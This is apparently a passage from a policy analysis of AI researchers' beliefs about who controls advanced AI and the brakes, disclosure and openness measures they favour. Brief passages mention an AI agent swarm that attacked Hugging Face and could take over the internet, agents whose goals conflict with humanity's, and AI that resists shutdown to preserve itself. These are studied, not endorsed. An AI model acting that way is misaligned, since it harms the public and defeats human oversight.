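Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He called the current models a "gold mine" and argued that an extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

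He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify that the lab was keeping its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outside evaluators could be useful even without a slowdown, and any slowdown would need someone like them to detect cheating.

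*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still thought that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

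The belief that no lab can slow down alone seems roughly right about long delays but wrong about short ones. Anthropic delayed its next model and OpenAI paused training in the summer, and both remained near the front. But Anthropic chose a much shorter wait for itself than its chief executive recommends for everyone, as one would expect if competition makes each additional week more damaging to the lab.

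Even the full waiting period might delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress accelerates. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, well short of the year or two Amodei had hoped for. The delays were short because researchers could keep working with their best existing AI, which was only slightly worse than the new one.

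The result depends on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The waiting period also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it begins work on its successor, a benefit that the total delay doesn't measure. Still, Gould and Bostock's reasoning is plausible, and it suggests that Amodei would need to get most of his extra year from other limits.

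### An agreement to halt superintelligence

Another group of researchers has drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train any model and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Since the members wouldn't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how people use them. People could keep using today's safe applications.

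The drafters believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Engineers don't write a modern AI's behaviour line by line, so they can't find and fix a bad goal as they would an ordinary software bug. The drafters expect automated training to produce agents whose goals conflict with humanity's interests.

Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and the drafters agree that competition pushes labs to go too fast. They favour different brakes largely because they disagree about alignment. A slowdown is enough if a year or two of research would probably solve the problem, but it only postpones the disaster if nobody knows how long a solution will take.

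They also seem to differ about what governments can achieve. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping the chip controls. His main fear is an authoritarian state in the lead, and a halt that China obeyed would protect against that as well as an American lead would. A halt would not protect against it if China could hide a large training project, so the case for a halt depends heavily on whether inspectors can find chips and monitor their use. Better training methods would make inspection harder over time, because a smaller group of chips, which is harder to detect, could then train a dangerous model.

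People can support a halt for reasons other than misalignment, as the drafters recognise. Someone who expects a company to align superintelligence perfectly may still fear what its owners or a government would do with it. People who believe that founders or states control AI can therefore support the same agreement as those who believe no one controls the race.

### Would a brake concentrate power?

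Drago worried that an organisation able to stop everyone else's AI would have extraordinary power. It could let favoured projects continue or use safety as an excuse to suppress rivals. People who fear state control have good reason to worry most about the agreement to halt, because it would require governments to know where nearly all advanced chips are.

Supporters of a brake can reply that an uncontrolled race may concentrate power even more, if the winner gets an AI that nobody else can match. But if several labs would otherwise stay roughly level, the brake could be the greater danger. The risk also depends on the brake's design. A limit that expires unless several governments renew it, with inspectors who can report violations but can't grant exemptions, would be harder to abuse than a permanent licensing office under one president.

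Houghton's worry about hidden models is easier to answer, because Amodei's waiting period restricts the lab's own use of the model, which matters most for self-improvement. A rule that only delayed public release would leave a lab free to use its best AI in private, which could widen the gap between insiders and everyone else.

Critics also say that a brake would protect the leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change the labs' incentives. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A competitor in second place could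 read this as a plan to keep the labs in their current order.

Whether a shared brake would entrench the leading labs depends on the rule. A waiting period for frontier models slows the leader most, because a lab several months behind could keep working with its existing models and catch up. A common cap on growth in computing power would tend to preserve the labs' current ranking. The fear of regulatory capture therefore applies more to some brakes than to others, and is a reason to examine each proposal.

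The proposals have won little support so far outside the company that made them. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November plan was received coolly, although Altman and Musk had responded favourably to his September essay. In Congress, Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed the employees' statement and called for mandatory rules. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a much smaller commitment than a shared limit, but it might start the communication that such a limit would require.

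The New York legislator Alex Bores doubted that the labs' lobbyists were asking for the same things as their researchers. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores is a critic of the industry, and OpenAI may have had reasonable objections to particular bills. But a shared brake requires someone to check that each lab has slowed down, so a lab that wants a shared brake has a strong reason to support some form of mandatory audit.

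## What surveys and interviews of researchers show

A handful of surveys and interview studies have asked AI researchers for their views. Founders' emails and open letters come from people who were unusually powerful or willing to speak up, but surveys can also reach other researchers. To find out whether beliefs about who controls technology are related to choices of safety measures, a study has to ask the same people about both and compare their answers. Several teams have asked about both, but hardly any have made the comparison.

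### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019. All had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Academics were more likely than others to reply, and a third of the respondents were still PhD students. The answers are seven years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think today.

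Respondents rated how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's interest if it could strongly shape advanced AI, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five randomly chosen organisations. A 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults had included similar questions.

| Organisation | Average trust, AI researchers | Average trust, US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
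| An intergovernmental research body, like CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | – |

Researchers outside the United States gave their own government 1.33 and their own military 0.83.

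In the earlier model, these scores correspond roughly to C and S, the harm someone expects from control by a lab or by a state. They don't measure who the respondents expected to be in control. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the scientific bodies researchers trusted most had only a small role in developing and managing AI. Many respondents may therefore have expected control to go to organisations they trusted less.

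Researchers and the public differed most about the military. An American voter and an AI researcher could both have expected the Pentagon to take charge of AI but disagreed about whether labs should help it.

Trust also varied with where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from China rated their trust in the Chinese government at 1.30 on average, compared with 0.14 for those with one from the United States, but these averages come from only 14 and 27 people. Workplace did not significantly predict trust overall, though academics trusted Google slightly more than industry researchers did (1.40 against 1.25).

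Respondents also rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully, again from 0 to 3. They rated the risks of competition between the US and China lowest, at 1.77, while the American public gave them 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the wording was partly responsible, because researchers might have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them. A researcher could therefore have given a low score either because they saw no race or because they thought nobody could control it.

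### Distrust of the military and refusal to work for it

The same survey asked about one form of government partnership, work for the military and intelligence agencies. About 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons for their country's military. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. More respondents supported Google's withdrawal from Project Maven (59%) than opposed it (9%). Nearly a third (31%) said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, though answering a survey did not commit them to doing so.

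Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the respondents who most distrusted the military were also the most opposed to working for it, so their survey does not establish that distrust explains the opposition to weapons work. The answers on logistics suggest that distrust was at most part of the explanation, since 44% supported that work and only 14% opposed it, even though trust in militaries was low. CSET's 2020 survey of AI professionals also found that views depended on the type of project.

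### What researchers would publish

Zhang and colleagues asked how freely researchers should share seven parts of their work. About 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. The figures for code and training data fell in between.

The 22% is easy to misread because it includes only respondents who chose "every time", the highest of six levels. The average score for trained models was 3.46 out of 5, where 3 meant that researchers should be encouraged to share them and 4 meant that they needed a very strong reason not to. Most respondents seem to have leaned towards publishing models without wanting to make it a duty.

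A majority of respondents, about 59%, also agreed that research institutions should practise *pre-publication review*, while 33% disagreed. The survey described this as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. It would last at least an hour and involve the lead and senior authors, and it could end in a decision to withhold part of the work.

People who knew more about AI safety research, or who wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support review. But neither factor predicted how openly they wanted researchers to share their work. Respondents may have favored openness in general and review only for risky research, so they could consistently support both.

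The measure of openness may also have been too crude. Each respondent saw three of the seven parts, chosen at random, and their score was the average of the three answers. Someone who saw methods, results and algorithms would probably score higher than someone with identical views who saw code, data and models. This adds noise, which makes a real link harder to detect.

The survey described AI safety research as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A respondent could want much more of it without having any view on who the operators should be, so the finding also doesn't show what respondents believe about who controls technology.

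Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly on sharing. The widest gap was on sharing trained models, where academics averaged 3.54 and industry researchers 3.05. Only 42 people from industry answered that question, which could be too few to detect a real difference.

### Open source and responsibility in the 2024 survey

O'Donovan and colleagues reached many more people five years later. They collected authors' names from AI papers on a preprint server and emailed 99,516 of them between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4.3% of those invited. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is a better guide to academic opinion than to opinion inside frontier labs.

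Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open-source, and a majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. These results are consistent with commentators' expectation that people concerned about concentrated power favor openness, but they don't establish it, because the team's 2026 paper doesn't report how many respondents held both views. If 60% of a sample hold each of two opinions, the share who hold both could be anything from 20% to 60%.

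The survey's questions also match the theories only loosely. The survey didn't define "open-source", so some respondents may have been thinking of published code and others of downloadable weights. A professor may resent industry's influence over research agendas because it draws away students and funding, without expecting companies to control powerful AI.

Two thirds of respondents thought that whoever builds an AI system should be responsible for what it does, and more than half supported open models, so at least a sixth must have held both views. The two are in tension because developers who publish a model's weights can't control what others do with it. Respondents who held both may have meant that developers should answer for design flaws but not for every later misuse. A law that held developers responsible for everything their systems do would discourage open releases.

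The team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), found that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for using AI safely. It also found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which presumably means in decisions about how people use AI rather than what researchers develop. Researchers can apparently want less corporate influence over research without wanting more public influence over it.

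### Does believing in inevitability make people want speed?

The clearest link in the 2024 survey is between believing that AGI is inevitable and wanting developers to build AI as quickly as possible. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 29% of all respondents wanted AI built that quickly and about four in ten did not.

These figures limit how strong the link can be. Even if everyone who supported maximum speed was among the 51% who thought AGI inevitable, at least 22% of the sample thought it inevitable but did not support maximum speed. That is more than two fifths of those who thought AGI inevitable. People who accept that AGI will come can therefore still disagree considerably about how fast to go.

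The two beliefs may be linked without either causing the other. Tech Brew also reported that people who believed in inevitability were more likely to see more benefits than risks in AI. Enthusiasm could explain both answers, since people who like a technology may find it easier to believe in and may want it sooner. But a respondent who wanted speed to keep a rival country from getting AGI first would have given the same two answers for a different reason.

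Respondents' answers about their single biggest worry give a rough idea of how many were preoccupied with who controls AI. Power concentration accounted for 3.9% of answers, the profit motive for 3.2%, and technology companies for 2.1%. One answer could fall into as many as three categories, so at most about 9% expressed any of these worries. Only 0.2%, or about seven people, named geopolitics, which suggests that few respondents in the summer of 2024 saw a race between countries as the main danger.

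These categories probably miss some fears about control. Malicious use was the largest category, at 10.6%, and one answer in it named "armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" among the bad actors. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that people who worried about misuse seldom gave details. Without details, it is unclear whether they feared misuse by criminals or by AI companies, and these fears are reasons for opposite measures.

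### Will labs keep their best models to themselves?

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers to predict what labs would do with AI that could meaningfully help to develop frontier models, including whether they would keep it secret. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits.

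Of the 25 interviewees, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The team recruited ten of the 25 through professional contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. They looked for people with contrary opinions, but researchers who find the subject silly were probably less likely to agree to an interview.

Field and colleagues give two counts of how many people expected labs to keep such models for internal use. The count in the abstract is 17 of the 25. In the text, 20 people clearly addressed the question: ten expected internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even adding all six to the ten gives only 16. The lower count seems safer, since it leaves out people whose answers were unclear or conditional. The team used the AI model Claude to sort the transcripts for such counts, and one person developed the themes,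 so small differences between counts deserve little weight.

Interviewees gave several reasons why a lab might keep a model to itself. In 12 interviews, people said that releasing the model would help competitors. Ten brought up computing power, because a chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six thought labs would want to stop the capability from spreading.

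In ten interviews, people said that labs depend on revenue and investors and so can't afford to hold products back. A start-up founder thought researchers forget that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". In seven interviews, people expected the government to step in, and one lab researcher predicted an FBI raid. Three interviewees thought the knowledge would get out anyway, through staff who change jobs, espionage or independent discovery.

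Researchers thus cited competition as a reason for both secrecy and release. People who agree that rivalry drives the labs can still make opposite forecasts, depending on whether they think the labs compete mainly for research progress or for customers. One PhD student expected labs to do both, keeping their largest models private and selling smaller ones trained on the larger models' outputs.

OpenAI withheld an internal version of Astra in the summer of 2026 but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. So far this looks more like a delay than a decision to keep the technology for itself.

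Interviewees who expected secrecy did not necessarily favour it. Those who thought internal use was likely were more likely to worry about oversight and the lack of outside scrutiny, though Field and colleagues did not quantify this link. By "internal", interviewees generally meant closed to the public but not necessarily to the government, so some may have been imagining both secrecy and a partnership with the government.

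### Disclosure or red lines

The same interviewees discussed *red lines*, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI crosses them. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

One problem is how to specify the limit. A forecaster at a non-profit explained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it corresponds to the danger it is meant to prevent. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a model could exceed that score harmlessly or become dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it, because almost any use of software to improve software could count.

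Interviewees also saw enforcement as a problem. A researcher at a frontier lab called verification "a nightmare", and some interviewees thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had the same worry about a shared brake. People who fear state control therefore have a reason to oppose red lines, however dangerous they think AI is.

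Interviewees also disagreed about when limits should apply. A limit that applies too early could block useful work, and one that applies too late is useless. One lab researcher expected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might cross it without much happening.

According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency. The text reports only five who clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits, often without being asked. Both can be true, because someone can want labs to report more and also want red lines. The most common proposals were mandatory reports on how far labs had automated their research, more visibility into internal use, and continued human oversight.

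Those who preferred disclosure mostly argued that, because it is uncertain how AI will develop, policy should be able to adapt, and whoever adapts it will need more information. This argument applies equally whether a founder, a board or a government is in charge, which may be why disclosure appealed to people who disagreed about most other things.

A former lab researcher argued for crude rules, describing red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The same person was particularly worried that whoever automated AI research first would gain permanent control over AI's future. The interview excerpts don't connect the two remarks, but they fit together. Someone who expects a single winner and trusts no one in that position has reason to prefer a rule that leaves no room for judgement over an expert regulator whom the winner might influence.

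### Labs, universities, and whether AI can be controlled at all

Most researchers at frontier labs told Field and colleagues that they saw a clear path to automating AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of judging which new ideas are worth pursuing. All the lab researchers reported regular discussions of the subject at work, which some said their leaders encouraged. One PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

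Researchers disagreed about why lab insiders were more confident of rapid progress. A former lab researcher thought it was because insiders had watched AI improve quickly and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Interviewees at the labs added that academics who believe in rapid progress tend to leave for the labs. AI now does much of the labs' own coding and research, which supports their forecasts but doesn't show that insiders are better at predicting who will control the technology.

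A professor from China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and wanted to make money, and that people on Chinese social media thought an intelligence explosion was years away or impossible. If these attitudes were typical in 2025, American researchers who feared a race to superintelligence may have been racing partly because they wrongly expected Chinese companies to do the same. One professor's impression is weak evidence, though, and Chinese companies may have changed their plans since.

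*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports an earlier survey on whether anyone can control advanced AI. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 replies. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated nine statements about AI and said how soon they wanted AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

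Field found that answers clustered into two views. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that operators could always switch them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw AI as a tool generally wanted AGI sooner.

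The clearest example is the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. Only about 7% of respondents never wanted AGI, so the second average comes from very few people.

The description "two world views" may also be too neat. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some of the links were stronger, but many people must have combined opinions from both clusters.

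The survey shows that a belief about technical control, meaning whether people can get AI to do what they intend, can go together with a preference about speed. Someone who regards AI as a perfectly obedient tool may fear a dictator more than someone who expects it to disobey everyone does. The survey had no questions about dictators, companies or open models.

The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field concluded that better explanations of the basic ideas should come first. That might help, but worried people also have more reason to read about the subject. Safety researchers, who are both worried and well-read because of their work, probably account for part of the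 pattern.

### How individuals reason from a fear to a measure

Interviews can show why a person with a given fear wants a given measure, which these surveys couldn't. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report on 17 interviews with safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and diversity of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. Several interviewees criticised MIRI's work, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. The most recent interviews are nearly three years old, so some interviewees may have changed their minds.

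The researcher Nora Belrose gave the most complete argument for openness based on a belief about who would control AI. She put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, and of AI locking in extreme inequality at around 5%. She feared that elites would control AI while ordinary people could no longer earn a living by working. She thought more people would share in the gains if everyone had their own AI system, so she supported open-source models. She accepted that these models would make misuse more likely, but didn't think the risk of terrorism was big enough to outweigh the benefits.

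In terms of the small model, Belrose put C high and M low, so release was the natural choice. She also thought open models might slow AI development, because competitors that gave their models away would take revenue from OpenAI and leave it less to spend on research. Kimi K3 later put that kind of price pressure on the American labs, but development has sped up, so this part of her argument looks weak.

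Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also distrusted the leading companies. She said that a few firms were putting the whole world at risk and would profit disproportionately if their plans worked. She wanted regulation and public pressure to restrain them, and emergency powers for governments to shut down data centres running a dangerous model. She objected to safety researchers who hoped to steer AI through private deals with the labs.

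Belrose and Elmore both feared what a few companies would do with AI, but they recommended nearly opposite remedies, seemingly because they disagreed about how dangerous the technology itself was. Spreading AI widely is a reasonable way to break up the companies' power if an AI takeover is very unlikely. But if any powerful model could cause a catastrophe, spreading it multiplies the danger, and somebody has to be able to stop it.

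Alex Turner, another interviewee, would have preferred AI to develop more slowly but opposed proposals for a pause. He saw them as a panicked reaction to stories of AI takeover that he considered baseless, though he thought an AI might take over if a person told it to. Surveys that offer only fixed answers risk misrepresenting views like his by counting them as simply for or against slowing down.

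Others started from the belief that nobody was in control. David Krueger, who later co-wrote the 2026 interview study, thought the underlying problem was that humanity is very bad at global coordination. He wanted researchers to show policymakers what regulation could realistically achieve and how little anyone understands about neural networks. Ben Cottier was interested in how an international watchdog could detect large training runs. He conceded that regulation might slow careful countries and let reckless ones get ahead, but still favoured buying time because he wasn't optimistic that researchers would find good alignment methods quickly.

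Interviewees mostly criticized secrecy. Ajeya Cotra thought that some safety researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results. One argument was that secrecy is a sign of poor research, because secret work gets little outside criticism and people with impressive results are tempted to share them. This may be true of a small non-profit, but it applies poorly to frontier labs, which have strong commercial reasons to hide what works best.

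Cotra compared AI development to cars driving through fog in a landscape with spikes, piles of gold and a cliff at the end. Clearing the fog would let the drivers go faster towards the gold, but she would still clear it, because they were heading for the cliff anyway. The comparison assumes that drivers who see the cliff will brake, but they may keep accelerating if they believe the others won't brake.

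The interviewees also disagreed about working closely with the labs. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind might be fuelling a race, five thought it was probably bad that they existed, although concern for safety had helped to motivate all three companies. Three interviewees thought safety researchers were too close to the labs. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI's wide release of ChatGPT might have helped by making policymakers pay attention. His argument supports public access to a model, even if the company keeps the weights.

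Counts from these interviews are incomplete because not every topic came up in every interview. Seven people stressed regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it, but the other eight may also have had opinions on it.

### What nobody has compared

None of these studies compares all five theories of control with support for openness, secrecy and government partnership. Schuett and colleagues also didn't make this comparison, since they asked experts about lab practices, not about who would end up in control. The other large surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues reviewed mostly concern forecasts or general attitudes to risk. One asked 2,778 researchers, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction, but their answers to that question don't show whom they would trust to prevent it.

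Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing researchers' trust in organisations with their views on publication, because they asked about both in the same survey. But each respondent saw a random selection of organisations and of parts of research, so probably fewer than 50 people rated both OpenAI and the sharing of trained models. The team also withheld individual answers to protect respondents' privacy, so others can't make the comparison.

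A survey of how beliefs about control relate to support for safety measures would ask each person how likely various actors are to end up directing powerful AI, how harmful control by each would be, and which measures they support. If 60% of people who expect company control support open weights, compared with 50% of people who expect state control, detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group, by the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. CSET's 160 respondents or Field's 111 would be far too few. A sample the size of O'Donovan and colleagues' would be ample if it included enough people from the labs.

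| Study | Beliefs about control | Measures | Link that the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Trust in companies, governments, militaries and international bodies | Sharing research, pre-publication review, military work | Concern for AI safety goes with support for review, but not with views on sharing |
| Aiken and colleagues (CSET) | Trust in employers, companies, the government and the military | Defence contracts | People with experience of defence work are more positive about it |
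| Schuett and colleagues | None | Lab practices, including audits and notifying governments | Lab staff rate the practices higher on average than other groups |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Whether AGI is inevitable, and whether industry has too big a role in research | Open-source models, speed of development | Thinking AGI inevitable goes with wanting speed |
| Field and colleagues | Whether labs will keep their best research models internal | Red lines, disclosure | Expecting internal use goes with worry about oversight (no figures) |
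| Field | Whether people can control AI, not which people | How soon to build AGI | Seeing AI as a controllable tool goes with wanting AGI sooner |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | Fears about companies, inequality and failed coordination | Open source, regulation, pauses, secrecy | Individuals' own reasoning, without statistics |

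## Does the belief drive the choice, or does the employer drive both?

Suppose a large survey found that researchers who think diffusion is inevitable are much more likely to support open weights. The correlation would have at least three possible explanations.

Researchers' beliefs might lead to their choice of safety measure. For example, a researcher who concludes that nobody can stop a capability from spreading might see no point in withholding it, and so support release.

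The employer's interest might lead to the belief. An engineer at a company that profits from releasing models gets used to defending releases, and may come to believe a convenient defence such as "it will spread anyway". Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which looks for it in AI systems, defines it roughly as selectively seeking and reading evidence to favour a conclusion one already leans towards. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares people who earn their living from AI with the tobacco company representatives who assured the public that cigarettes were safe. Safety researchers could be suspected of the same bias, because their grants depend on AI being dangerous.

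Something other than the employer might also drive both the belief and the choice. People who distrust governments may doubt that any state could contain AI and also dislike restrictions on publishing it. People who think today's models are fairly harmless may expect that nobody will bother to contain them, and may also see little danger in releasing them.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when circumstances change.

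| Explanation | A researcher moves from a company that releases its models to one that doesn't | A company stops releasing its models |
|---|---|---|
| The belief leads to the measure | The researcher keeps the belief and still backs open weights | Believers still back open weights, and some object or leave |
| The employer's interest leads to the belief | Support for open weights fades, and the belief fades with it | Staff accept the new policy and find reasons for it |
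| Estimated risk or politics leads to both | Neither changes unless the person's view of the risk or politics does | Neither changes, but new evidence of danger moves staff at rival companies too |

A job change can therefore show whether the employer matters, but it can't easily separate the effect of the belief from that of politics or estimated risk. Researchers could separate them more easily with an event that changed people's forecasts of who will control AI without changing how dangerous they thought it was. Kimi K3 came fairly close, because it showed that open models could nearly catch up, but it also threatened the American labs' prices, which gave their staff a financial reason to change their minds.

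Some people also change their minds first and then look for an employer who agrees. Field and colleagues' interviewees thought academics who expect rapid progress tend to leave for the labs. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by the time he published his new view of openness, but his view could have changed before or after he left.

### Two invented companies

An invented example shows how employers could produce the whole correlation. One company releases its models, and 80 of its 100 staff think diffusion is inevitable. Another keeps its models closed, and 20 of its 100 staff think so. At the open company 90% of staff back open weights, and at the closed company 20% do. Within each company, the percentage is the same for staff who think diffusion is inevitable and staff who don't.

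| | Believers who back open weights | Others who back open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open company | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Closed company | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both together | 76 of 100 (76%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Someone who surveyed all 200 people without asking where they worked would find a gap of 42 percentage points. The phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no answers and is 0 when they are unrelated, would be about 0.42. But within each company, the belief makes no difference to the choice.

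The belief may still matter, even though the employer accounts for the whole gap in support for open weights between believers and the rest. Believers are 60 points more likely than the rest to work at the open company (80% against 20%), and its staff are 70 points more likely to back open weights. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.7 gives 0.42, the full 42-point gap. Perhaps people joined the open company because they thought diffusion inevitable, and their colleagues then persuaded nearly everyone to back open weights. In that case the belief affected their choice of measure through their choice of job. But the table would look the same if the company had hired people at random and taught them both opinions.

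The example does count against one simple version of motivated reasoning. If individuals adopted the belief to justify a measure they already backed, supporters of open weights would hold it more often than colleagues who opposed open weights. But in the open company, 72 of the 90 supporters and 8 of the 10 opponents hold it, or 80% of each group.

Real data would also be noisier. The closed company has only 20 believers, so even if a survey found 20% support in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way. A study needs many people whose opinions are unusual for their workplace, and they may be the hardest to find.

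### What Meta's changes of policy show

Meta has changed its policy on open weights while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has continued to express much the same fear of concentrated power. In 2024 he called open source necessary for a positive AI future, partly so that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also said that releasing the Llama models didn't undercut Meta's revenue, whereas an open release would undercut companies that sell access to their models. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, compared those remarks with his position in July 2025. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but now said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta had to be careful about what it open-sourced.

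Meta's business was changing too. It hired a new research team and began to favour models it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes as purpose-built for Meta's products. Apart from a few selected partners, outsiders could use the model only through Meta's apps. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, though Meta hoped to open later versions.

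In August, Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks other people discussed (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). That day, Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta hadn't decided whether to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 when it launched the model in September.

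Then, on October 12, Meta announced its most capable models so far in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and offered them only through its own services. Three days later it published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasted this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

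So Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power explains, at best, only part of what Meta released. He expressed it when Meta gave away its best models, when it gave away nothing new, and when it gave away a weaker model but kept its best ones closed. Meta's commercial position predicts these changes better. A company that is behind and doesn't sell access loses little by giving models away, and may gain a following. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), members of an online forum for users of open models recognised this tactic, and some said Llama gave Meta an early advantage because so many projects built on it. But by October Meta had nearly caught up with the leaders and had something to sell.

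But Meta's models also became more capable over the same two years, so growing danger could explain the changes too. Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that open-sourcing AI might not be safe after a significant change in its capabilities. That counts in his favour, since he named the exception before Meta had much to gain from using it.

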